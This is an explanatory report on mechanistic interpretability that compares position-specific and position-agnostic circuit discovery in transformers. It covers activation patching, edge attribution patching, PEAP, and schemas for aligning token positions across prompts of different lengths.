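# Position-specific and position-general mechanisms in transformer circuits

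## What does it mean for a circuit to be tied to a token position?

A circuit is a small part of a language model's computation that reproduces much of what the whole model does on one task. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs. In a typical study, researchers pick a narrow task, generate hundreds or thousands of prompts from a fixed pattern, and look for the parts of the model that the answer depends on.

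A position-specific circuit includes or excludes each connection separately at each token position, so it can include an attention head only at the last word of the prompt. A position-agnostic circuit includes or excludes each connection at all positions at once. The choice affects the circuit's size, its score, and what anyone can infer from it about prompts that are longer than those in the study or worded differently.

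### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, is the standard test model for circuit research. It adds a second vector to each token's vector to encode the token's position in the sequence, so the same word starts with a different vector as the fourth token than as the tenth.

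Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top guess.

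GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. An attention head moves information between positions. At every position it computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position i with the key at each position j up to and including i, and a softmax function turns the comparisons into weights A_ij that add up to 1. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream at i:

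output at i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices. The weights A determine where the information comes from, and the two matrices determine what the head copies. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the vector at each position separately. If the model needs a name from the start of a sentence to finish it, some attention head therefore has to carry the name to the later position.

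A transformer applies the same learned matrices at every position. On a 14-token prompt, an attention head runs 14 times, once per position, and "this head matters at the last token" is a claim about one of those runs.

Researchers draw a transformer as a computation graph. Each attention head and each MLP block is a node, or component, and it receives an edge from every upstream component because its input is a sum of earlier outputs. Researchers can draw each component once, or draw a separate copy for each token position, in which case attention adds edges between positions. A position-specific circuit is a subgraph of this larger, unrolled graph.

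### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

Activation patching is the usual way to find which parts of a model matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose answer is "Paris". The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is "Rome". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one internal activation with its value from the clean run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark.

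Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction denoising and note that it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests whether that activation is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone changes nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. In either direction, patching detects only what differs between the prompts. Both sentences above ask where a landmark is, so patching between them will not reveal a component that recognises a question about location.

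Ablation removes information instead of swapping it. The crudest method sets an activation to zero, an arbitrary value that can disrupt later components that rely on the activation's typical value. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of prompts determines what is removed.

To measure the effect, most studies use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, here Logit("Paris") − Logit("Rome"). A component that raises the logits of all cities equally leaves it unchanged. Faithfulness then expresses how much of the full model's score the circuit retains on its own. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common version:

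faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

In this formula, m(G) is the logit difference of the full model, m(C) is the logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit, and m(∅) is the baseline that remains after ablating the circuit too. The ideal ratio is 1, but it can exceed 1 when the circuit outperforms the full model, and it can fall below 0. Simpler versions drop the baseline and divide m(C) by m(G).

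### The indirect object task

Much of the vocabulary for positions in circuits comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject. S1 and S2 are John's first and second mentions, S1+1 is the token right after S1, and END is the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

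A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output and found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this, 16 of which form the main pathway.

| Head type | Number | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | S1+1 | S1 | Copies information about "John" onto the following token |
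| Duplicate-token | 3 | S2 | S1 | Signals that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | S2 | S1+1 | Gives the same signal, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | 4 | END | S2 | Passes the signal on and turns the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | END | IO | Copies "Mary" to the output |

The other ten are two heads that make the right answer less likely and eight backups. The backups complicate the whole approach because when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name-movers, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

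This is a position-specific circuit. Each head counts as part of it only at the token position matching its role, and the ablation removes the head at every other position. Counting by position makes the circuit look much smaller. Its 26 heads are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

The circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when run alone. It did worse on a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. Using a targeted search, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference.

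The 87% figure also depends on whether the ablation distinguishes between token positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-scored the circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and got consistently lower values when the ablation did not. When they ablated edges instead of whole heads and kept positions distinct, which they consider the best match to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%. The same list of heads can therefore score below or above 100%, depending on the ablation method.

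Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects, and filled the slots only with words one token long. A given index might still hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, so they computed the averages for mean ablation separately within each template, which makes the measurement as well as the data depend on the fixed format.

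The other task that recurs in this literature is greater-than, from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The model must complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with an end year above 32. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that recovers 89.5% of the model's performance. In this circuit, attention heads bring the start year to the last token, and late MLP blocks raise the probability of larger numbers.

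### Four meanings of "position"

So far, this report has used "position" in several senses without distinguishing them. It can mean the absolute index of a token, counted from the start of the prompt; the distance between two tokens; a role, such as "second mention of the subject", whatever the index; or a rank among items of the same kind, such as the first name or the third box in a list.

In a single prompt all four pick out the same token. They come apart once the prompt changes length. Take the standard example, a version with a few words in front, and another with two extra words in the middle:

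| Prompt | Index of S1 | Index of S2 | Distance | Rank of "Mary" among the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | 4 | 10 | 6 | first |
| After lunch, when Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | 7 | 13 | 6 | first |
| When Mary and John went to the big old store, John gave a drink to | 4 | 12 | 8 | first |

Three different heads could attend from John's second mention to his first in the original prompt. The first always attends to token 4. This also works on the prompt with the big old store, but on the lunch prompt the head attends to "when" instead. The second always attends six tokens back, which works on the lunch prompt but fails on the one with the big old store. The third attends to an earlier copy of the current token, which works on all three prompts. Observing where the heads attend on the original prompt alone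 could not distinguish them.

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send END both the name to avoid and the position where that name first appeared, and that the position has the larger effect. To separate the two, they patched in these heads' outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so the model still got the answer right on average. When they kept the name information correct but swapped the positions where Mary and John first appeared, it fell to −0.99, and the model favoured John.

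Wang and colleagues also patched from prompts with longer openings, like the lunch example, and the logit difference barely changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after). The location signal therefore doesn't depend on the absolute index, at least over the range they tried. They suspect that the heads encode the distance between S1 and S2, but say they do not have a complete answer. The experiment can't confirm this, because a longer opening doesn't change the distance, the roles or the order of the names. A decisive test would add words between S1 and S2, as in the "big old store" example.

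The choice of corrupted prompt raises the same issue. Heimersheim and Nanda consider several corruptions of a prompt of the form "John and Mary ... John", where the answer is Mary, the second name. Changing it to "Mary and John ... Mary" makes John the answer but keeps the answer second. Patching between these two prompts can reveal components that encode which name is the answer, but will miss any that encode whether it comes first or second. Changing the original prompt to "John and Mary ... Mary" alters both the name and its place, so patching reveals both kinds of component but doesn't distinguish between them.

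An item's rank matters most in lists. Rai and colleagues used prompts that put several objects into lettered boxes, such as a key into box D and a rose into box C, and then ask what one of the boxes holds. They searched for a separate circuit for questions about each item, from the first to the eighth. In Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that item and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The eighth item also comes later in the prompt and closer to the question, so rank may not be the only reason for the drop.

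Greater-than prompts all come from one template and have the same number of tokens, so index, distance and role never vary independently. We therefore can't use them to tell which of the three a circuit depends on.

### A method without positions and a mechanism that works at any position

"Position-agnostic" describes a search method and should not be confused with "position-general", which describes a mechanism. Automated searches estimate each edge's importance with an attribution score, a gradient-based approximation of the effect of patching it, and many combine the scores from all positions before deciding whether to keep the edge. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) object in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this treats a component as equally relevant everywhere in the input. Practice varied among the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared. Three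 intervened at specific tokens, three at all tokens, and one used specific tokens to find its circuit and all tokens to test it.

A mechanism in a model is position-general if it performs the same computation wherever its inputs occur. A circuit found by a position-agnostic search is not evidence of this. For example, a position-agnostic search on greater-than prompts may well return an edge that matters only at the final token. The published circuit will list that edge without a position, so a reader could easily assume the edge is position-general even though nobody has tested whether it is.

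A head can also work at many positions even though a circuit lists it at only one. The IOI circuit lists the duplicate-token heads only at S2, but Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on strings of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Two of the three duplicate-token heads attended strongly from a token to its earlier copy, 100 tokens back, so their matching is general across index, distance and role. The third head did not show this pattern on random tokens. In ordinary web text, it mostly attended to the current token, but it attended to an earlier copy when the token was a repeated name.

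A circuit found on fixed-format prompts may reflect the format rather than how the model works more generally. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results, strictly speaking, hold only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain them. But researchers studied IOI to understand more than its 15 templates, and GPT-2 small also names the right person in sentences that fit none of them. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) sets out three possible explanations: the model uses the same components in the same way, uses the same components differently, or uses different components.

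Early studies disagree about whether a model uses the same circuit when the prompt for a task changes. Nainani and colleagues altered the IOI prompts and found that the model reused every component of the original circuit, with some additional edges. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) conclude in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that different templates activate different circuits for the same task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of prompt variants across four tasks and three models, and found that each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other in only 43 pairs.

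A failure to transfer is ambiguous, though. A circuit pinned to tokens 4 and 10 will fail on the lunch prompt even if the model does exactly the same thing three tokens later, because the circuit's description specifies the wrong positions for that prompt. But the model may also use other heads for the longer sentence, in which case the failure reflects a real difference in how the model processes the two prompts.

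## What is lost when each edge gets one score for all positions?

Finding a circuit by activation patching alone would mean patching each edge separately, running the model each time and recording the change in the output. With a separate copy of every component at every token position, Haklay and colleagues count almost 600,000 edges in GPT-2 small on an average IOI prompt, and about 26 million in Meta's Llama-3-8B. Automated searches instead estimate the effects from gradients, but adding up each edge's estimates over the whole prompt can hide an edge that matters a great deal at only one or two tokens.

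### Estimating a patch from a gradient

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v, u outputs the vector z_u on the original prompt x and z_u* on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. Patching the edge sends z_u* to v, while every other component still receives z_u. The effect of the patch is the resulting change in a metric M, usually the logit difference.

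EAP estimates that change without running the patch. The gradient ∇_v M(x) is a vector with one number for each coordinate of v's input, and each number is the rate at which M changes as that coordinate increases. If M responded to v's input along a straight line, multiplying the change in the input by this rate would give the exact effect. M does not, so the product is only a first-order approximation:

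M(x with the edge patched) − M(x) ≈ (z_u* − z_u) · ∇_v M(x)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. For example, if the patch changes u's output by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (4, 1), the estimated rise in the logit difference is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1.

The formula needs the gradient with respect to this edge's contribution to v's input. Because that input is the sum of all contributions, this gradient equals the gradient with respect to the whole input, so all edges into the same input share one gradient. EAP therefore needs two forward passes (one per prompt) to collect the outputs and one backward pass to collect the gradients, however many edges the graph has. It then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k.

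Syed and colleagues tested the ranking against circuits researchers had found by hand for IOI, greater-than and Python docstring completion. They compared EAP with ACDC, an automated search that runs real patches and needs a forward pass for each one. EAP recovered the circuits better overall, although ACDC did better on one of the three tasks.

### Cancellation and overestimation

A component outputs a vector at every token position, so an edge has a separate estimate at each one. Let Δ_t be the change in u's output at position t, and G_t the gradient at v's input there. The usual score is

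score = Σ_t Δ_t · G_t

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies EAP to a language model that is not a transformer. It specifies summing over token positions and vector coordinates first, then averaging over prompts. After the sum, the score no longer shows where in the prompt the edge matters.

The sum is a first-order estimate of the effect of patching the edge at all positions at once. This is a sensible quantity for a position-agnostic circuit, which can only include the edge everywhere or nowhere. But Haklay and colleagues describe two problems with treating the sum as a measure of the edge's importance.

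One problem with summing an edge's scores across positions is that positive and negative scores cancel. If edge A scores +100 at one position and −98 at another, and edge B scores 5 at each of three positions, A's total is 2 and B's is 15. B ranks higher, even though A's effect at either of its positions is about twenty times as large as B's at any position.

This could happen in IOI. A name-mover head copies the names it attends to. Replacing Mary with an unrelated name would weaken the signal for "Mary" and lower the logit difference. Replacing John would weaken any signal for "John" that the head also copies, which would raise the logit difference. The edge that carries the names into this head would then have a negative score at Mary's position and a positive one at John's.

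Summing scores across positions can overestimate an edge even when all the scores have the same sign. If edge C scores 40 at one position and zero elsewhere, while edge D scores 10 at each of six positions, D ranks above C with a total of 60 to 40. Taking absolute values before summing would fix the ranking of A and B but leave this one unchanged.

| Edge | Scores at the positions where it has an effect | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
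|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100, −98 | 2 | 198 | 100 |
| B | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 60 | 60 | 10 |

Haklay and colleagues associate cancellation with low recall, because the search misses edges that matter, and overestimation with low precision, because it includes edges that matter little. Cancellation is the more clear-cut error. D has a larger total effect than C, at least to first order, so its score is too high only if the circuit can include an edge at a single position. C then contributes 40 with one edge, while D needs six edges to contribute 60.

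To see how often this matters in practice, Haklay and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI and ranked them under different rules. Their reference ranking sums absolute scores over all positions and prompts, so positive and negative scores can't cancel. To measure cancellation, they compared it with a ranking that sums the signed scores over positions within each prompt, then sums the absolute values of those totals over prompts. To measure overestimation, they compared the reference ranking with one that uses only the largest absolute score in each prompt.

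For each comparison, they calculated the share of top-ranked edges in one list that were missing from the other. The choice of prompts alone would cause some disagreement, so as a control they applied the same rule to three subsets of the data and compared the resulting lists.

| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
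| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

About one in six of the top 1% of edges therefore depends on how the method combines positions, more than four times the disagreement between subsets of the data. The order of the edges also changes, as the rank correlation between the two lists at the top 1% is 0.76 for cancellation and 0.77 for overestimation, compared with 0.98 or higher in the controls.

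Still, more than 80% of the top edges stay the same, and these figures come from one task in one small model. We also can't tell from this comparison which ranking is more accurate, because all of them combine the same gradient estimates and none uses real patches.

### Earlier methods that kept positions apart

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had already scored positions separately in *AtP*, treating a component at each token position as its own node. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, this gives DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla 2.7 billion neuron nodes. They proposed using gradient estimates as a filter and then checking the highest-scoring nodes with real patches. The checks catch nodes whose scores are too high, so the main danger is a node that matters but scores too low to get checked.

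They found that attention often produces such misses. Suppose a head compares its query with two keys and the scores are 5 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.993 and 0.007. It is almost flat here, so a small change in the higher score barely affects the weights. If a patch lowers that score from 5 to −5, the gradient estimate is that the first weight will fall by 0.07, but it actually falls by 0.99. AtP*, their improved method, solves this by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

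AtP* also addresses a kind of cancellation unrelated to positions. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may nearly cancel. A small error in estimating one can then make the total look far smaller than it is. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. In Pythia-12B, an open model, both this change and recomputing the softmax reduced the number of misses among attention nodes, with most of the improvement coming from the softmax. The repeated backward passes also recovered some neurons that the plain estimate had ranked far too low.

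Kramár and colleagues ranked nodes but did not assemble them into circuits. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built circuits from attention heads at particular positions, using a gradient-free method called CD-T.

CD-T splits a head's output into an "irrelevant" part, which is its average over a set of reference prompts, and a "relevant" part, which is its deviation from that average. It carries both parts through the later layers, using rules that keep their sum equal to the real activation. Terms that depend only on the relevant part remain relevant, and all other terms, including products of the two parts, count as irrelevant. A head's score for a later component is the size of the relevant part that arrives there divided by the size of the irrelevant part. The search starts with the output as its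 target, selects the heads with the highest scores, makes them the new targets and repeats.

The two parts always add up exactly, but assigning mixed terms to the irrelevant part is a convention, so the scores are not exact patch effects either. The scores also ignore sign, so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel when the method adds them up. As a result, a head that pushes the model towards the wrong answer can score as high as one that pushes it towards the right one. Hsu and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it helps CD-T find the IOI heads that make the right answer less likely.

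The CD-T results don't uniformly favour treating positions separately. The most faithful circuit for IOI consisted of heads at specific positions, but the most faithful circuits for greater-than and docstrings consisted of whole heads. The greater-than result is surprising because the task's prompts line up token by token, which should make it the easiest case for a position-specific method.

### How PEAP scores an edge

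Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), adds positions to EAP. For an edge between two components at the same position, it uses the EAP formula without the sum over positions, so the edge gets a separate score at each position.

That formula can't score a connection between different positions, and those connections exist only inside attention heads. A head's output at position i is

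z_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · v_j

where v_j stands for the value W_V · x_j from the earlier formula. The softmax that produces the weights A_ij takes the scores q_i · k_j / √d, where q_i is the query at position i, k_j is the key at position j and d is the length of these vectors. PEAP gives the head three edges from every position j up to and including i: one for the value, one for the key and one for the query. On the 14-token IOI prompt there are 105 such pairs of positions, so each head has 315 attention edges.

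For the value edge, PEAP replaces v_j with v_j* from the counterfactual prompt and keeps the attention weights fixed. The head's output at i changes by W_O · A_ij · (v_j* − v_j). This captures a change in what the head copies from position j.

For the key edge, it replaces k_j with k_j* and recomputes the softmax. The attention weights must add up to 1, so if the head attends less to position j, it attends more to other positions. The values stay the same, so this captures a change in where the head attends.

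The head compares the query from the receiving position i with every key k_j. To get a separate query edge for each j, PEAP uses the counterfactual query q_i* in the comparison with k_j, keeps the original query in the other comparisons, and recomputes the softmax.

Each of these replacements gives a new head output z_i*, and the score of the edge is

(z_i* − z_i) · ∇_(z_i) M(x)

where the gradient is now taken at the head's output. PEAP therefore computes everything inside the head exactly and approximates only what happens afterwards. AtP* uses the same idea for queries and keys, but gives each one a single score that covers every position it interacts with. PEAP can separate, say, John's second mention looking at the first from John's second mention looking at Mary.

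The separate query scores don't necessarily add up to the effect of replacing the whole query. If the new query raised its dot product with every key by the same amount, the softmax would return the same weights, and the full replacement would have no effect. Raising only one dot product would still shift attention towards that key, so the individual edges could all have nonzero scores.

PEAP then averages each edge's score over the prompts. This is simple for the greater-than task, where token 7 has the same role in every prompt. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans, to match up tokens. The scores keep their signs when averaged, so an edge that raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half can score near zero. AtP* avoids this by taking absolute values for each pair of prompts before averaging.

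Choosing the edges with the highest scores can produce disconnected fragments, so PEAP builds its circuit backwards from the output at the last token. At each step it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. When the circuit reaches the desired size, PEAP deletes any component with no path back to the input. An edge with a very high score can therefore be left out if the edges after it score too low to connect it to the circuit.

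### What the estimates miss

Separate scores are useful only if the estimates are good, and a linear estimate can be far off. Syed and colleagues plotted EAP scores against the effects of real patches on the docstring task and found a fairly weak relationship (R² = 0.27), with EAP overestimating the effects by about a factor of two. EAP also fails completely when the gradient of the metric is zero. This rules out some natural metrics, such as the KL divergence between the outputs of the patched and original models, because EAP takes the gradient where the two outputs are identical and the divergence is at its minimum.

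Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network. If δ is the change in the patched activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, then

true effect − linear estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

For the five components with the largest true effects in GPT-2, the average error was 18% of the range of true effects on IOI and 44% on greater-than. On IOI, attention head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from zero) ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate. Adding the second-order term in five small steps reduced the error on IOI to 3%.

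Recomputing the softmax removes only the error from the nonlinearity inside the head, which casts some doubt on how much PEAP gains from it. Zhang and Wang found that, for MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and almost uncorrelated with it. But for queries and keys, which feed straight into a softmax, Kramár and colleagues found that recomputing the softmax made a major difference, so PEAP probably does remove an important source of error.

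How well the estimates work also depends on the kind of component. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with real patches on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006, so the estimates were practically useless. Replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a different way of tracing an output back through a network, raised the correlation to 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

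Averaging over more prompts won't necessarily remove the errors in attribution patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, show that the estimate for a given component tends to be wrong in the same direction across prompts, so the errors don't cancel out. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. This consistency also makes the errors easier to correct. On a fact-completion task, they measured each component's typical error with real patches on a few prompts and used it to adjust the averages for other prompts, which reduced the error in those averages by 75% to 79%.

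Other errors would remain even with perfect estimates, because all these methods change one thing at a time. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a query and a key both depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the weights are 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180. But removing either the query or the key alone also lowers it by 180, so adding the two effects gives 360.

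Edin and colleagues also describe an interaction between positions, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a patch blocks attention to the first position, the softmax moves that weight to the second, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. The output also stays at 1 if the patch blocks only the second position, but it falls to 0 if the patch blocks both.

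PEAP would give both of these key edges a score of zero, even though the head needs at least one of them. A score summed over positions would also miss them, because the gradient at each position is close to zero. The value edges are more informative, because changing one of the two values from 1 to 0 halves the output. If a prompt mentions Mary twice before the blank, PEAP could therefore detect that a head copies her name from both places but miss the keys that make the head attend to those places.

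## How can positions be matched across prompts of different lengths?

PEAP scores each edge at each token position of a single prompt. A circuit for a whole task needs scores that hold over hundreds of prompts, and the obvious approach is to average the scores at token 1, then at token 2, and so on. That works only if the prompts line up, and these two don't:

- The war lasted from 1453 to 14
- The Black Plague lasted from 1347 to 13

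Suppose the model splits each start year into two tokens, as GPT-2 small does in the greater-than task, and every other word is one token. Token 5 is then "14" in the war prompt and "from" in the plague prompt, so an average at token 5 mixes the start century with a preposition.

Averaging by index also dilutes real effects. If an edge scores 10 at the last two digits of the start year in both prompts and zero elsewhere, its average is 5 at token 6 and 5 at token 7. More prompt lengths would spread the score across more positions and lower each average.

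*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) keeps positions separate when the prompts come from a template and sums over positions when they don't. The summing discards positional information for prompts that resemble ordinary text.

### One template or a few chosen tokens

The simplest solution is to generate every prompt from one template and fill each slot with the same number of tokens, as in the greater-than task. Even then, the alignment depends on the tokenizer. Llama-3-8B splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so a prompt ending in "17" is unnatural input. Haklay and colleagues found that the model answered none of the greater-than prompts correctly, so they could study the task only in GPT-2 small.

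Wang and colleagues used a looser alignment for IOI, matching only five role tokens (IO, S1, S1+1, S2 and END) and letting the words in between vary. Those five were enough for a faithful circuit, but choosing them requires knowing the task and the model well. A circuit defined on these roles also cannot include an edge that matters at "store" or at the comma.

### Schemas

A schema, as Haklay and colleagues define it, labels the whole prompt. It is an ordered list of spans, each covering a run of consecutive tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one span. One possible schema for the two prompts above has eight spans (the numbers in brackets are token positions):

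| Span | War prompt | Plague prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Article | The (1) | The (1) |
| Subject | war (2) | Black Plague (2–3) |
| Verb | lasted (3) | lasted (4) |
| From | from (4) | from (5) |
| Start century | 14 (5) | 13 (6) |
| Start year | 53 (6) | 47 (7) |
| To | to (7) | to (8) |
| End century | 14 (8) | 13 (9) |

The circuit search runs on an abstract graph with one position per span. This schema has eight spans, so the abstract graph has the same structure as the model's real graph on an eight-token prompt, however long the actual prompts are.

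Each abstract edge e corresponds to a set of real edges in prompt x, written f_x(e). If e connects component u at span s₁ to component v at span s₂, f_x(e) contains every real edge from u at a token in s₁ to v at a token in s₂. When an attention head at the last token reads from the subject, f_x(e) contains one value edge in the war prompt and two in the plague prompt, one from "Black" and one from "Plague". Attention within the subject span involves one pair of positions in the war prompt and three in the plague prompt, because each word can attend to itself and "Plague" can also attend to "Black".

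The score of an abstract edge is the sum over its real edges, averaged over the dataset D:

g_S(e) = (1/|D|) · Σ_x Σ_(e′ ∈ f_x(e)) g_x(e′)

Here g_x(e′) is the PEAP score of real edge e′ in prompt x. If the value edge from "war" scores 6 in one prompt, and those from "Black" and "Plague" score 1 and 6 in another, the abstract edge scores (6 + (1 + 6)) / 2 = 6.5. PEAP then builds its circuit in the abstract graph as usual.

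The model can't run on an abstract graph, so Haklay and colleagues test the circuit by translating it back into real edges for each prompt. They keep every real edge that corresponds to an abstract edge in the circuit and ablate the rest. If the circuit includes the edge from the subject to the last token, the plague prompt keeps the edges from both "Black" and "Plague", although "Black" contributes little. The same abstract circuit therefore contains more real edges on longer prompts, and they report its average size.

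A schema still sums edge scores within each span, so cancellation and overestimation remain possible. For example, if the edges from "Black" and "Plague" scored +5 and −4, they would sum to +1. Shorter spans reduce both problems, but they are harder to match across varied prompts.

### Generating a schema automatically

Writing a schema by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues also automated it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. Claude receives three groups of five prompts and drafts a schema for each group. It then receives all 15 prompts and the three drafts, which it merges into one schema. Next it tries to apply the merged schema to each prompt. It has up to three attempts, with an explanation of what went wrong after each failure. If the schema fits fewer than 80% of the prompts, the process starts again.

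Claude then labels each prompt in the dataset in a separate call. An automatic check verifies that all the spans are present and in the right order, and that each token belongs to exactly one span. It accepts an empty span only after several failed attempts. Haklay and colleagues discard prompts that fail the check and accept a run only if at least 90% of the prompts pass.

The results varied a lot between runs of the same pipeline. For one IOI dataset in GPT-2 small, 48%, 92% and 89% of prompts passed in three runs. Three runs were usually enough for at least one success. A labelling that passes can still put a word in the wrong span. When a person applied the same schemas by hand, their labels matched the pipeline's on 82% to 100% of the spans, depending on the task, the model and the version of the pipeline.

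A schema based only on the text may not suit the computation inside the model under study. To address this, Haklay and colleagues give Claude a saliency mask, which marks the tokens that most affect the model's output. The score of token t is

s(t) = ‖e_t · ∇_(e_t) M(x)‖

where e_t is the token's embedding, the dot here means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and the bars give the length of the resulting vector. A softmax turns the scores into shares, and the mask marks every token whose share exceeds 1/n in a prompt of n tokens. On an eight-token prompt, the threshold is 12.5%.

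In the prompt "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to", the mask marks "Matthew", "afterwards" and both mentions of "Michael". Masks for similar prompts also mark a comma or an "and", so Claude is instructed to give a token its own span only if the mask marks it in many of the examples.

For greater-than, Claude put all four digits of the start year into one span without the mask, but with the mask it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-written schema does. The mask scores each of GPT-2's tokens separately, and the two halves of the year have different functions. In the war prompt, the model needs the "53" because the end year has to be above 53, while the century already appears again at the end of the prompt. If the whole year were one span, a circuit would have to include an edge from both halves or from neither.

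### What a schema takes for granted

The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the standard IOI example, Mary comes first, so S1 can attend to IO. If the sentence starts with "When John and Mary", IO can attend to S1 instead, and the original edge doesn't exist. Haklay and colleagues therefore split IOI into two datasets, each with its own schema and circuit.

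Putting both names into one span would have kept the data together, but it would also have mixed signals from the name to output with signals from the name to avoid. One of the paper's generated schemas still puts "Jason and Crystal" in a single span, called "Primary Subjects".

Schemas also have no gold standard. Haklay and colleagues judge a schema mainly by whether it leads to small, faithful circuits, and the best choice may depend on the model. In Llama-3-8B, their hand-written IOI schema, which builds on research into GPT-2 small, did slightly worse than the generated ones.

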